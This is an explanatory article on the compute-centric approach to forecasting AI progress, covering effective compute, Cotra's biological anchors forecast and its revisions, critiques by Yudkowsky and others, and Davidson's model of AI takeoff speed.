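# The compute-centric model of AI progress and its use in forecasting timelines and takeoff

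## Effective compute and the claim that it sets what AI can do

The compute-centric model is a way of forecasting AI progress from the amount of computation used to train AI systems. Its premise is that this computation, adjusted for the quality of the software, determines which tasks an AI system can do and so which it could take over from people. The best-known uses of the model are by two researchers at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra used it to estimate when "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI with an impact on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. In a 2023 report, Tom Davidson used it to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to do a fifth of all cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them.

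The approach is older than either report. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces it to Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who predicted human-level AI from estimates of how many operations a brain performs per second. In 1988 Moravec expected human-level AI in 2010, and in 1999 he expected it in 2040. Cotra also forecast improvements in algorithms and converted them into an equivalent amount of extra computation, which gives a measure called "effective compute".

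Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025) point out in *GATE*, an economic model of AI automation from the research group Epoch AI, that computation did not have to matter so much, since a cleverly designed program might have reached general intelligence on modest hardware. They base their confidence in the importance of computation on the success of deep learning and on scaling laws, simple equations that predict a language model's performance from its size and the amount of text it learns from.

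### From FLOP to effective compute

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the number of FLOP used to train a model. For language models, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses this approximation. A model with 100 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens would take about 6 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Nvidia's H100 chip performs around 10^15 FLOP per second, so one chip would take about 19 years and a thousand chips about a week, if they ran without stopping.

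Because these quantities are so large, forecasters count them in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a factor of ten, so four OOMs are a factor of 10,000. Running a finished model also takes computation, called runtime compute. Developers pay for training once but for runtime compute every time someone uses the model.

A count of physical FLOP leaves out improvements in software. Better architectures, training algorithms and data let developers get more out of the same chips. Software efficiency is how much a unit of training compute achieves relative to the same unit with the software of a reference year, usually 2020. The yardstick is a fixed result: Ho and colleagues call an algorithm twice as good as another if it gets the same benchmark score with half the compute. Suppose, then, that new software reaches the old capability with a third of the compute. Each FLOP now does work that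 used to take three, and software efficiency is 3. Effective compute is the product:

effective compute = software efficiency × training compute

A run of 10^25 physical FLOP with the new software counts as 3 × 10^25 effective FLOP. The developer can train the same model with a third as much compute, or use as much compute as before and reach a capability that would have taken three times as much with the old software. In a 2026 newsletter post, Epoch AI plots capability against training compute and shows better software shifting the whole line to the left. A single number can describe this shift only if the shift is the same size at every point on the line.

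Hernandez and Brown (2020), then at OpenAI, made an early calculation of this kind in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, while the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 image classifier, fell by a factor of 25. Multiplying the two gave a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. They defined the software part as how much more efficient it was to train the models of 2018 than to scale up those of 2012 to the same level, using more compute, parameters, data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". They called the estimate more speculative than the rest of their paper.

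Ho and colleagues later wrote the idea into a scaling law. The standard form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the model's prediction error, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues replace N and D with "effective" parameters and data, which grow by a fixed percentage each year even when the physical quantities stay the same. Software therefore enters the equation purely as a multiplier on the inputs. Effective compute is then about six times effective parameters times effective data.

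### Four claims inside the premise

The endpoint in most of these forecasts is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defines as AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Cognitive tasks include anything a person could do remotely and the thinking involved in on-site work, such as a plumber's diagnosis of a leak, but not the physical work itself. "Readily" means that adapting workflows to the AI would be profitable and would take under a year for an organisation that prioritised it.

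To say that effective compute sets what AI can do is to make four claims at once, and each can fail on its own:

1. Some amount of training compute would have been enough to train AGI with the algorithms of 2020.
2. Software progress only lowers that amount.
3. Capability rises continuously with effective compute.
4. The share of tasks that AI can perform follows from effective compute.

Nobody can test claim 1 directly, because the amount of compute in question is far beyond any training run of 2020. Davidson's precise version also gives experts in 2020 two to five years to experiment with the chips and design a training run. A sceptic can still argue that some necessary idea was missing and that no quantity of chips would have made up for it. Davidson's companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, explains that Cotra's framework allows some probability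 that "no amount would be enough". In that case the arithmetic no longer works, because an infinite requirement divided by any finite gain is still infinite. AGI would then require a new paradigm, which Davidson's framework does not represent. A related concern is that Davidson models software and compute as inputs, but not the data and practice environments that training also needs.

The key word in claim 2 is "only". The claim can be made true by definition, if the efficiency gain from any advance is defined by how much compute the old software would have needed to match it. Hernandez and Brown note that scaling up DQN, an early game-playing system, to the level of the Go champion AlphaGo could have taken a thousand times as much compute or more, and that a comparison with brute-force search gives an astronomical number that may not mean much. Forecasting requires a stronger version of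 claim 2, in which the compute savings that researchers measure on existing capabilities also reduce the compute needed to reach AGI.

Distillation, the training of a small model on a larger one's outputs, is hard to express as a gain in effective compute. It greatly reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities, but, as Epoch AI notes, a developer whose largest run so far used 10^25 FLOP cannot use it to surpass that run's capabilities with another 10^25 FLOP. Erdil and colleagues point out that new architectures might do the opposite, making previously unattainable tasks possible while barely reducing the compute needed for existing ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that efficiency gains grow with the scale of training, in which case no single multiplier can describe them.

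Claim 3 rules out jumps in capability, but it allows fast progress. AI could still go from modest to general ability within a year, as long as it improved continuously. The claim would be false if a small addition to compute or research produced a very large gain in capability, because AI would then cross most of a measured distance in one step. Davidson found the specific arguments for such jumps unconvincing. His personal estimate was about a 6% chance of a substantial jump around the human range, meaning more than ten years of earlier progress arriving at once.

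Claim 4 connects training runs to the economy, and Erdil and colleagues express it as a formula. Below some threshold of effective compute, the share of tasks that AI can automate stays at its starting level. Above the threshold, the share rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute until it reaches 100%. If the threshold is four OOMs below the requirement for full automation, each OOM above it automates a quarter of the tasks that AI could not automate at the start. They chose this shape for convenience, and their model would work with any other.

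The assumption that tasks can be ranked on a single scale of difficulty is harder to defend, and Davidson himself doubts it. AI has the advantage where memory helps, training data is plentiful, or checking an answer is easier than finding one, and it may lag badly elsewhere. He suggests that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people worked in agriculture, with methods that brought them nowhere near automating the rest. If AI follows that pattern, its capability could keep rising smoothly with compute while the share of tasks it can automate stalls.

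Runtime compute complicates the mapping further, since a model often does better when it has longer to work on a problem. In an example from Erdil and colleagues, a hundredfold increase in runtime compute lifts a model trained with 10^30 FLOP to the level of one trained with 10^31, though this substitution stops working after a few orders of magnitude. Runtime compute also affects whether AI can automate a task it is able to perform. Davidson says AI can "readily automate" a task only if there is enough runtime compute to run the copies needed to replace everyone now doing it.

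### A distance and a speed

If the four claims hold, a forecaster can follow one quantity, the effective compute in the largest training run. It has three factors:

effective compute in the largest training run = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

Erdil and colleagues put the price of an H100 at about $30,000, which gives roughly 10^18 FLOP per dollar over a year of use. Running $1 billion of these chips for a year would give 10^27 physical FLOP, ignoring the cost of cooling, networking and power. With a software efficiency of 3, that is 3 × 10^27 effective FLOP.

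Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add:

g(effective compute) = g(software efficiency) + g(FLOP per dollar) + g(dollars spent)

Adding the rates is exact when they are logarithmic, as OOMs per year are. A software improvement acts faster than a better chip design because it raises the value of every chip already in place, while the new design helps only with new purchases.

In an illustrative case with round numbers, physical training compute grows 4x a year and software efficiency grows 3x a year. The growth in physical compute comes from cheaper computation (about 1.3x) and bigger budgets (3x).

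| Factor | Growth per year | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | 3x | 0.48 |
| FLOP per dollar | about 1.3x | 0.12 |
| Dollars spent | about 3x | 0.48 |
| Effective compute | 12x | 1.08 |

If physical compute grows 4x a year and software efficiency grows 3x, effective compute grows by 1.08 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. If AGI required four more OOMs, reaching it would take about 3.7 years at that rate. It would take 8.4 years if only software improved and 6.6 if only physical compute grew. Eight OOMs would take 7.4 years with both growing. The 4x rate is close to the 4.1x a year that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites for notable models. The 3x rate is much less certain, and using the best guess of 10x in the Epoch AI post would cut the original 3.7 years to 2.5.

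The example's least realistic assumption is that progress has a constant speed. Budgets cannot triple every year for long, so progress would slow, but AI that helps with research on chips and algorithms would speed it up. Davidson built his simulation largely to model these two effects.

The effect of an extra OOM is less obvious once AI has caught up with people. Better algorithms can be used to run more copies of a model, make it think faster or make it think better. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* gives one possible split for AI that already matches top human experts, in which each OOM gives three times as many copies, 1.25 times the speed, and a gain in quality of about 1.2 standard deviations on the scale of human professionals in a field. Six OOMs would then give about 700 times as many copies, nearly four times the speed, and a gain in quality of about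 seven standard deviations.

The evidence for the quality figure is weak, and the post presents the figure as speculation with huge error bars. GPT-4 had perhaps 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-3.5. It scored 1.2 standard deviations higher on the law-school entrance exam, but only half a standard deviation higher on the SAT. Both results are within the human range, and the extrapolation goes well past it.

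Forecasters accept this vagueness because other measures of progress are less suited to forecasting. Benchmark scores can't be added across tests, and equal gains on one test can represent unequal progress. Hernandez and Brown observe that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is far more impressive than going from 89% to 94%. Compute has a single unit, along with prices, budgets and long-run trends that forecasters can use. When progress is measured in that unit, they can estimate the time remaining by dividing the distance left by the speed of progress, and people who disagree about the date can find out which of the two they disagree about. Cotra measures the distance from the training runs of 2020 to transformative AI, while Davidson measures it from AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can perform all of them.

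## How Cotra's biological anchors turn compute into a date

The brain comparisons of Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg cover the cost of running a mind but leave out the cost of training one, which can be far larger. Training is the centre of Cotra's forecast, usually called Bio Anchors. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates how much compute it would take to train a transformative model, and then when somebody could afford that much. By "transformative" she means AI that would speed up economic growth about tenfold, from roughly 3% a year to 30%. The calculation has four inputs:

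1. the FLOP needed to train such a model with the algorithms of 2020, as a probability distribution
2. the rate at which better software lowers that requirement
3. the growth in FLOP per dollar
4. the most that anyone would spend on a single training run

Cotra combines prices and budgets to estimate the largest affordable training run in each future year. She then shifts her distribution of training compute requirements down to account for software progress since 2020, and calculates how much of it lies below the affordable amount. That share is her probability that somebody could have trained a transformative model by that year.

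### The compute requirement

Cotra puts the human brain at about 10^15 FLOP per second and assumes that a transformative model would need ten times as much, because the designs of 2020 were probably less efficient than the brain's. For three of her six anchors, she supposes that this model is an ordinary neural network and estimates its training cost with a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

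F is the FLOP the model performs per "subjective second", meaning a second of experience at human speed. For a language model, that is about three or four words of text. H is the horizon length, the number of subjective seconds the model must run for each data point it learns from. The last part, K × P^α, is the number of data points, which grows with the number of parameters P. In a worked example, Cotra sets K at 1,700 and α at 0.8.

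Cotra's example is a model that can learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. She guesses that it would need at least 3 billion parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second, somewhere between a bee's brain and a mouse's. Training it would then require around 65 billion data points. If each took an hour of play, training would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and cost $200 million, which Cotra thought explained why nobody had trained such a model.

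Cotra calls horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and considers anything from one second to several years plausible. One argument for long horizons is that neural networks learn slowly. GPT-3 read the equivalent of 3,000 years of text and was still much less useful than a person in almost any language-based job. A transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do, and evolution selected for that ability over generations lasting months or years. Shorter horizons might be enough if people reward a model for steps that tend to lead to later success, or if the model can chain short pieces of reasoning together. Skills learned on short problems might also carry over to long ones.

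Cotra splits the neural network anchor into short-, medium- and long-horizon versions, and adds three other anchors. For each, she estimates a median compute requirement and the probability that the anchor is the right one.

| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in a brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Data points of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
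| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Data points of 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Data points of 9 hours to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None | Requirement higher than every anchor | – | 10% |

The lifetime anchor multiplies 10^15 FLOP per second by a billion seconds to get 10^24 FLOP. Cotra raises this by three orders of magnitude, "somewhat arbitrarily", to 10^27, because AI models need far more experience than people and babies are born with useful instincts. That was close enough to existing budgets that she thought companies would already have built transformative AI if 10^27 were enough. She therefore ruled out anything below about 10^23, the amount used by the StarCraft-playing system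 AlphaStar, and discounted values up to 10^27, which raised the median to 10^28.

For the evolution anchor, she assumes the typical ancestor was about as complex as a nematode worm. If 10^21 of them were alive at a time and each performed 10^4 FLOP per second, 10^16 seconds of evolution would total 10^41 FLOP.

The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized computation and long horizons but cuts the parameters to 750 million, the number of bytes in human DNA. Cotra doubted it because a mouse's genome is about the same size. If the anchor were right, the video-game learner would have cost only a couple of million dollars to train, and researchers had tried and failed to build such systems.

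Cotra assigns the last 10% to the possibility that all the anchors are too low, in which case she assumes transformative AI won't arrive this century. She thought 25% could be reasonable, but not 50% or more, because AI had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with vastly less computation than evolution used.

If you add up the weights from the top of the table, you reach half the total near the medium-horizon estimate of 3 × 10^34 FLOP. That is between eleven and twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020.

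### The date and its revisions

For the other inputs, Cotra assumed that FLOP per dollar would double about every two and a half years and that software improvements would halve the compute required every two to three years. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, gives the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra also published an aggressive version with a median of 2040 and a conservative one with a median of 2090.

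By 2022 Cotra had moved her own median to about 2040, according to Alexander's 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Her recent writing suggests even earlier dates. In *Six milestones for AI automation* (April 2026), Cotra expected that within a couple of years AI systems would be able to continue AI research without people, however slowly. She expected that perhaps a couple of years after that, losing the AI systems would slow research more than losing the people.

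In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (November 2026), Cotra wrote that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. This is a conditional extrapolation, not a new median forecast, and she still reasons in terms of effective compute. She was responding to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which found that capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast over the past year as over the year before. Cotra now works at METR, an AI evaluation group, but had no part in the assessment. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check how much of the speed-up came from AI.

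### The input she studied least

Cotra called the report a work in progress and said that the weights depend on intuitions that differ from person to person. Her most consequential caveat, which Astral Codex Ten quotes, was that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other main component.

Her main source was Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers. They retrained six leading models released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet's original performance. The 2019 model, EfficientNet-B0, needed about 44 times less compute than AlexNet. On a curve fitted to the six results, the compute needed halves every 16 months.

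Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI. Researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark such as image classification, but they could not do so for a transformative task because nobody had yet trained a model to perform one. They would have to optimise for proxies instead, and progress might require separate advances in vision, language and movement. She acknowledged "massive room for judgment" and expected some readers to adjust the figure in the opposite direction.

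Later estimates put software progress at around 3x a year, though they vary widely. Small differences in the annual rate become very large over a decade:

| Assumption | Gain per year | Gain in ten years | OOMs in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement halves every 2.5 years (Cotra) | 1.3x | 16x | 1.2 |
| Requirement halves every 16 months (Hernandez and Brown) | 1.7x | 180x | 2.3 |
| 3x a year | 3x | 59,000x | 4.8 |

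Over ten years, Cotra's figure falls 3.6 orders of magnitude short of the 3x rate, and her downward adjustment explains only about one of them. The unadjusted 16-month halving time would still have left her about 2.5 orders of magnitude short. Most of the error came from treating image classification as a guide to frontier AI. Alexander's explanation is that measured software progress can differ by a factor of ten between tasks. Researchers had already made the easy gains on AlexNet-level performance, while harder tasks left more room for improvement.

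### Objections to the method

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, rejected the approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that we can learn little about what AI requires from the brain's computation, because a program built on different principles might need far less. He also expected new paradigms to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander's analogy is that people learned to build aeroplanes between 1900 and 1920, and no efficiency multiplier on the methods of 1900 captures that change.

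*Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* argues that most of this criticism concerns assumptions the report explicitly does not make about how transformative AI will be developed. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, defends the method as a way to set limits on the date. He points out that the calculation proceeds as if developers will build AI by brute force, and that a cleverer approach would only make it arrive sooner. Even on the evolution anchor, Cotra's figures give about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century, so the method can still inform a reader who distrusts the brain comparisons.

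According to this reply, 2052 is when brute force would probably succeed, and better ideas could arrive sooner. That implies a best guess earlier than 2052, as Yudkowsky concluded. He was right that the date was too late.

His expectation of a new paradigm has fared less well. Alexander finds that the scaling laws have mostly held and that no such shift has occurred. The main candidate is the reasoning models that arrived around 2024, which use much more runtime compute before answering, but Alexander considers this change too small to qualify. That judgement depends partly on how advances are counted, since a forecaster can convert almost any advance into effective compute after the fact. But whether reasoning models count as a new paradigm matters little for dates if they appeared while progress was already running ahead of Cotra's forecast.

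The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model added little to one assumption, that Moore's law would continue, because if computation keeps getting cheaper, it will eventually be cheap enough for any requirement. Alexander replied that continued hardware progress is one background assumption among many, and that the model is still useful because it turns that assumption into a date. The input that failed was the software forecast, not hardware prices. nostalgebraist had criticized that forecast too, citing its reliance on one paper about image classifiers as an example of how Cotra "spent time on the wrong things".

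Alexander adds support for this objection by noting that the forecast barely changes if only the human-brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days is kept. This medium-horizon estimate is almost exactly at the centre of the weighted mixture, so the other five anchors mainly widen the range of dates.

Marius Hobbhahn of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research thought that the range was still too narrow. Cotra gave the compute requirement a distribution spanning more than 20 OOMs, but used single values for the speed of software progress and the rate at which prices fall. Her aggressive and conservative versions partly address this by varying those inputs, but her headline probabilities, which gave only a 10% chance by 2031, do not include that uncertainty. Hobbhahn, who had two more years of data, also predicted faster software progress than Cotra had. A distribution for software speed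 would have made early dates more likely and shown how much the forecast depended on that input.

### Alexander's verdict

Scott Alexander's 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten concludes that the structure of Bio Anchors held up but that one bad input spoiled the forecast. Cotra came close on spending and FLOP per dollar, and so more or less predicted the data-centre boom. But the forecasts implied that effective compute would grow 3.6x a year, while Epoch AI's data gives 10.7x. On a log scale, software accounts for roughly three-quarters of that gap, and longer training runs, which Cotra had left out, account for much of the rest. A 2025 re-run of Davidson's model with the newer figures gives AGI in 2030, which Alexander notes matches current expectations.

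The evidence for the growth rates is good because forecasters can now compare them with what happened. No one has tested the compute requirement this way. Davidson reused Cotra's distribution for it, so the 2030 result corrects only the growth rates and still depends on her guess about how much compute is needed. The result agrees with current expectations, but those are also forecasts, and many of the people who hold them know Cotra's work.

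A simple calculation shows how much the unknown distance matters. Starting from 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and with growth held constant, effective compute would reach each anchor's median after the following number of years:

| Anchor | Years at 3.6x a year | Years at 10.7x a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 9 | 5 |
| Short horizon | 14 | 8 |
| Genome | 19 | 10 |
| Medium horizon | 21 | 11 |
| Long horizon | 27 | 15 |
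| Evolution | 32 | 17 |

At the faster rate, effective compute passed the lifetime estimate in about 2025 without producing an economy that grows 30% a year. It would reach the short-horizon estimate around 2028 and the long-horizon estimate around 2035. Nothing observed so far favours either of these two estimates over the other. Faster growth makes the choice of anchor less important, because effective compute would cover the seven OOMs between them in about seven years instead of thirteen.

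Alexander thinks the short-horizon anchor is already ruled out, because AI can do tasks that take people far longer than seconds. He relies on METR's "time horizon", which is how long a task takes a human when a model completes such tasks half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cites an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released early that year. But the horizon length in Bio Anchors describes the data a model learns from, not the tasks it can later perform. Cotra had allowed that skills learned over short horizons might extend to longer ones. If models that learned largely by predicting the next word can complete long tasks, that is, if anything, evidence for the anchors that require less compute.

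Forecasters have since looked for ways to estimate the compute requirement without biology. The AI Futures Project's model originally used METR's time horizons to estimate the effective compute needed for an "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading company would value more for coding than all its human software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has "huge weaknesses", because it is unclear what time horizon such a system would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. Unlike the comparison with brains, this uses something forecasters can observe, but they still have to judge how large a speed-up would indicate an Automated Coder.

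## How Davidson's model turns compute into a takeoff speed

In Cotra's calculation, AI progress follows its usual trends until somebody can afford to train a transformative model. Davidson's model adds the possibility that weaker AI helps to build its successors. It can therefore forecast how quickly AI will improve in the run-up to transformative AI, as well as when transformative AI will arrive.

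Davidson measures takeoff as the years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. The 20% starting point is fairly arbitrary, but it falls between 5%, which AI might reach through a few isolated successes such as automated driving, and 50%, by which point AI might already have transformed the economy. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, he estimates that AI at the 20% level could add about $10 trillion a year to world GDP, since about half of the world's $100 trillion output goes to labour.

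These milestones describe what AI could do if organisations adopted it. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson notes that regulation and safety concerns could delay AI's impact until long after the capabilities exist. He thinks impact probably matters more, but finds it harder to forecast. A fast takeoff in capabilities would leave less time to respond to warning signs or to do safety research on systems that resemble the dangerous ones. It would also make it more likely that one actor gains a decisive lead.

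### The effective FLOP gap

The distance in Davidson's model is the effective FLOP gap, which is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AGI than AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks. His best guess is 10,000 times, or 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs), and he considers anything from about 1 to 8 OOMs plausible. His evidence is indirect because nobody had trained AI at either level when he wrote.

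Davidson's median requirement for AGI is 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He thought 10^27 effective FLOP, about 300 times the largest training run at the time, would not be enough for the 20% level. If both estimates are right, the gap between that level and AGI is smaller than 9 orders of magnitude.

GPT-3's training run was about 300 times bigger than GPT-2's, or 2.5 OOMs. Davidson guesses that crossing the gap would take two more improvements of that size, or about 5 OOMs. Benchmark trends also suggested that future GPT models would solve some language tests with about 4 OOMs less compute than others, and economic tasks vary more than language tests.

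Comparisons between brains suggest a smaller gap. Among people, a 10% bigger brain goes with about 5 extra IQ points. A tenfold increase in size is about 24 successive increases of 10%, which would add 120 points. Davidson thinks that would be enough to cross the gap. A neural network ten times as large might need 100 times the training compute, which would make the gap 2 OOMs. He admits the extrapolation is heroic. It also doesn't account for AI's uneven strengths, which could let a fairly limited system automate many tasks long before AGI.

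The gap would be smaller if it is hard to automate only part of a job. Companies usually have to redesign a job to hand some of its tasks to AI, and if that is difficult enough, AI might need almost full human ability before it could readily take over even 20% of tasks. The gap would be larger if AI can reach the 20% level by training on ten-second problems but AGI requires month-long ones, since that difference in horizon length alone adds about 5 OOMs. Davidson's figure of 4 OOMs is a judgement about how to balance these considerations.

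### How AI speeds up its own development

Davidson first estimates takeoff speed as if nobody put the AI to work. He expects investors to "wake up" to AI's potential when it can automate about 6% of tasks. Developers would then devote a rapidly growing share of the world's AI chips to their largest training run, and the run's effective compute would grow by about 0.7 OOMs a year. Once that share reaches its limit, growth falls to about 0.4 OOMs a year. If the gap is 4 OOMs and effective compute grows by 1 OOM while the share is rising, the other 3 take most of the roughly eight years he estimates. A 2-OOM gap would take two or three years.

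The Full Takeoff Model, which Epoch AI coded, adds the effects of using the AI. At each time step, the simulation goes through a cycle:

1. The effective compute in the largest training run determines the share of tasks AI can perform. At the best-guess settings, 10^32 FLOP gives 20% and 10^36 gives 100%.
2. Automation raises the output of the economy and of research on software and chips.
3. That research makes software more efficient and computation cheaper, while a richer economy spends more on training.
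4. The next training run has more effective compute, so AI can automate more tasks.

The research part is a "semi-endogenous" growth model, in which improvements become harder to find, so steady progress requires ever more research. From past data, Davidson estimates that each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research doubles FLOP per dollar about five times. He gets about 1.25 doublings for software.

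If AI takes over a share x of tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, so each remaining task gets 1/(1 − x) times as much human labour. If AI raises output on its own tasks by only the same factor, total output also rises by that factor, so automating half of all tasks would double it.

But AI can do more than keep pace, because there can be many more copies of it than there were workers. The benefit depends on how well plenty of one kind of work makes up for a shortage of another. Davidson uses a standard formula from growth economics:

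Y = (average of y^ρ across all tasks)^(1/ρ)

Y is total output, y is the output on each task, and ρ sets the strength of the bottleneck. When ρ is negative, y^ρ falls to zero as output on a task becomes unlimited. The tasks left to people then set the limit, and the largest possible gain is

1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ)

Davidson's best guess for ρ is −0.5, which makes the exponent 3:

| Share of tasks automated | Smallest gain | Largest gain |
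|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25x | 2x |
| 50% | 2x | 8x |
| 75% | 4x | 64x |

The same calculation applies to research. If AI doubles the output of research and companies also double their investment in it, total research effort quadruples. This immediate gain shrinks as further discoveries get harder.

The formula gives infinite output when AI can do every task, so the full model reserves some tasks for machines and equipment. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no additional equipment would multiply GDP by about 6 and the pace of hardware research by about 100. In software research, the limit is the chips needed for experiments.

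In the simulations, automation makes takeoff about 2.5 times as fast. Davidson gets the same figure from a simple calculation in which r, the share of the distance still to go, falls from 0.8 to 0. This takes 0.8 units of time at a constant speed of 1, but 0.8²/2, or 0.32, if the speed is 1/r.

### Results

| Version | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation without automation | 8 |
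| Full model without automation | 12 |
| Full model with best-guess inputs | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations with varied inputs | 3 |

Takeoff lasts 0.8 years at the 10th percentile of the simulations and 12.5 years at the 90th. The median is lower than the best-guess result partly because Davidson threw out input combinations implying that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. That removed many of the wide gaps and lowered the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. The median is also lower because in some simulations AI research is easier to automate than other work, so AI is already speeding up research when takeoff begins.

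The median year for full automation is 2043 in Davidson's model, compared with 2053 in his version of the Bio Anchors forecast, which uses the same distribution for the compute requirement. He attributes about six years of the difference to help from AI before AGI and about two to faster growth in training budgets. With a lower distribution centred on 10^31 FLOP, the median year is 2034 and the median takeoff lasts 1.7 years. If AGI is easier to build, it arrives sooner and more abruptly, because the gap has to be smaller and developers can cover more of it by using a larger share of existing chips.

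Runtime compute could bring the date forward too. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and choosing the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Davidson calculates that if AGI takes 10^36 FLOP to train, there would be enough chips by the time it is trained to run about 10 trillion copies. Developers might therefore train a weaker model earlier and use more runtime compute on each task. He guesses that this could cut the training compute needed by 1 to 3 orders of magnitude, and including it in his forecasting model shortens the best-guess timeline by about five years.

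Davidson thinks superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would probably follow AGI in less than a year. AGIs would increase the labour available for software research more than tenfold, so software efficiency might double in a month or less instead of a year. He acknowledges that slow experiments or months-long training runs could delay this progress.

In the model, if the requirement for AGI stays the same, a wider gap slows takeoff but, counterintuitively, brings AGI forward. With a requirement of 10^36 FLOP, widening the gap from 4 to 6 OOMs lowers the 20% threshold from 10^32 to 10^30 FLOP. AI then starts to speed up research earlier and has longer to do so before AGI.

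### What the model leaves out

Davidson lists several limitations and considers how correcting each would change the forecast:

| Simplification | Likely effect of correcting it |
|---|---|
| Organisations deploy AI without delay | Later AGI and slower takeoff, though delays may be short in AI research and chip production |
| Workers move to new tasks without delay | Later AGI, because fewer people work on improving AI |
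| Capabilities improve continuously | Possibly a very fast takeoff, even across a wide gap |
| No data or training environments | Slower or faster takeoff, depending on how quickly they can grow |
| No model of investors' incentives | No stated direction; Davidson calls his investment assumptions "hacky" |

To account for these problems, Davidson added about 10 percentage points to the probability of a takeoff under one year, mainly because of possible jumps in capability. He also lengthened takeoff by about 30% in general. His median stayed at 3 years, but his 10th percentile fell to 0.3 years and his 90th rose to 20.

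A critic who examined the code found another assumption, that the requirements for early automation can be calculated from the gap between the 20% and 100% thresholds. Raising the AGI requirement to 10^39 FLOP and the gap to 7 orders of magnitude leaves the 20% threshold at 10^32, but lowers the 5% threshold more than tenfold, so investors "wake up" about two and a half years earlier. Learning that the hardest tasks need more compute should not, by itself, lower the estimate for the easiest ones. Davidson replied that if tasks are close together in difficulty above the 20% level, they are probably close together below it as well. That supports some connection between the two ranges, but not this exact formula.

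The critic also disputed Davidson's claim that slower takeoff means earlier AGI. The claim holds in the model when a user widens the gap and leaves the other inputs alone, but in reality whatever slows takeoff may also delay AGI. If AI is hard to fit into existing work, for example, the remaining human tasks may also be a tighter bottleneck. Changing ρ from −0.5 to −1.25 reduces the largest possible gain from automating half of all tasks from 8x to about 3.5x. With ρ at −1.25, a 7-OOM gap, and no option to substitute runtime compute for training compute, the model gives a slower takeoff and a later AGI.

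Another problem is that automation could create new tasks that AI can't do, so AI could master every task of 2020 without automating the economy. Davidson suggests including such tasks in the AGI requirement and assuming a stronger bottleneck. The critic replied that the requirement would then change over time, and that users would have to forecast much of the future before running the model.

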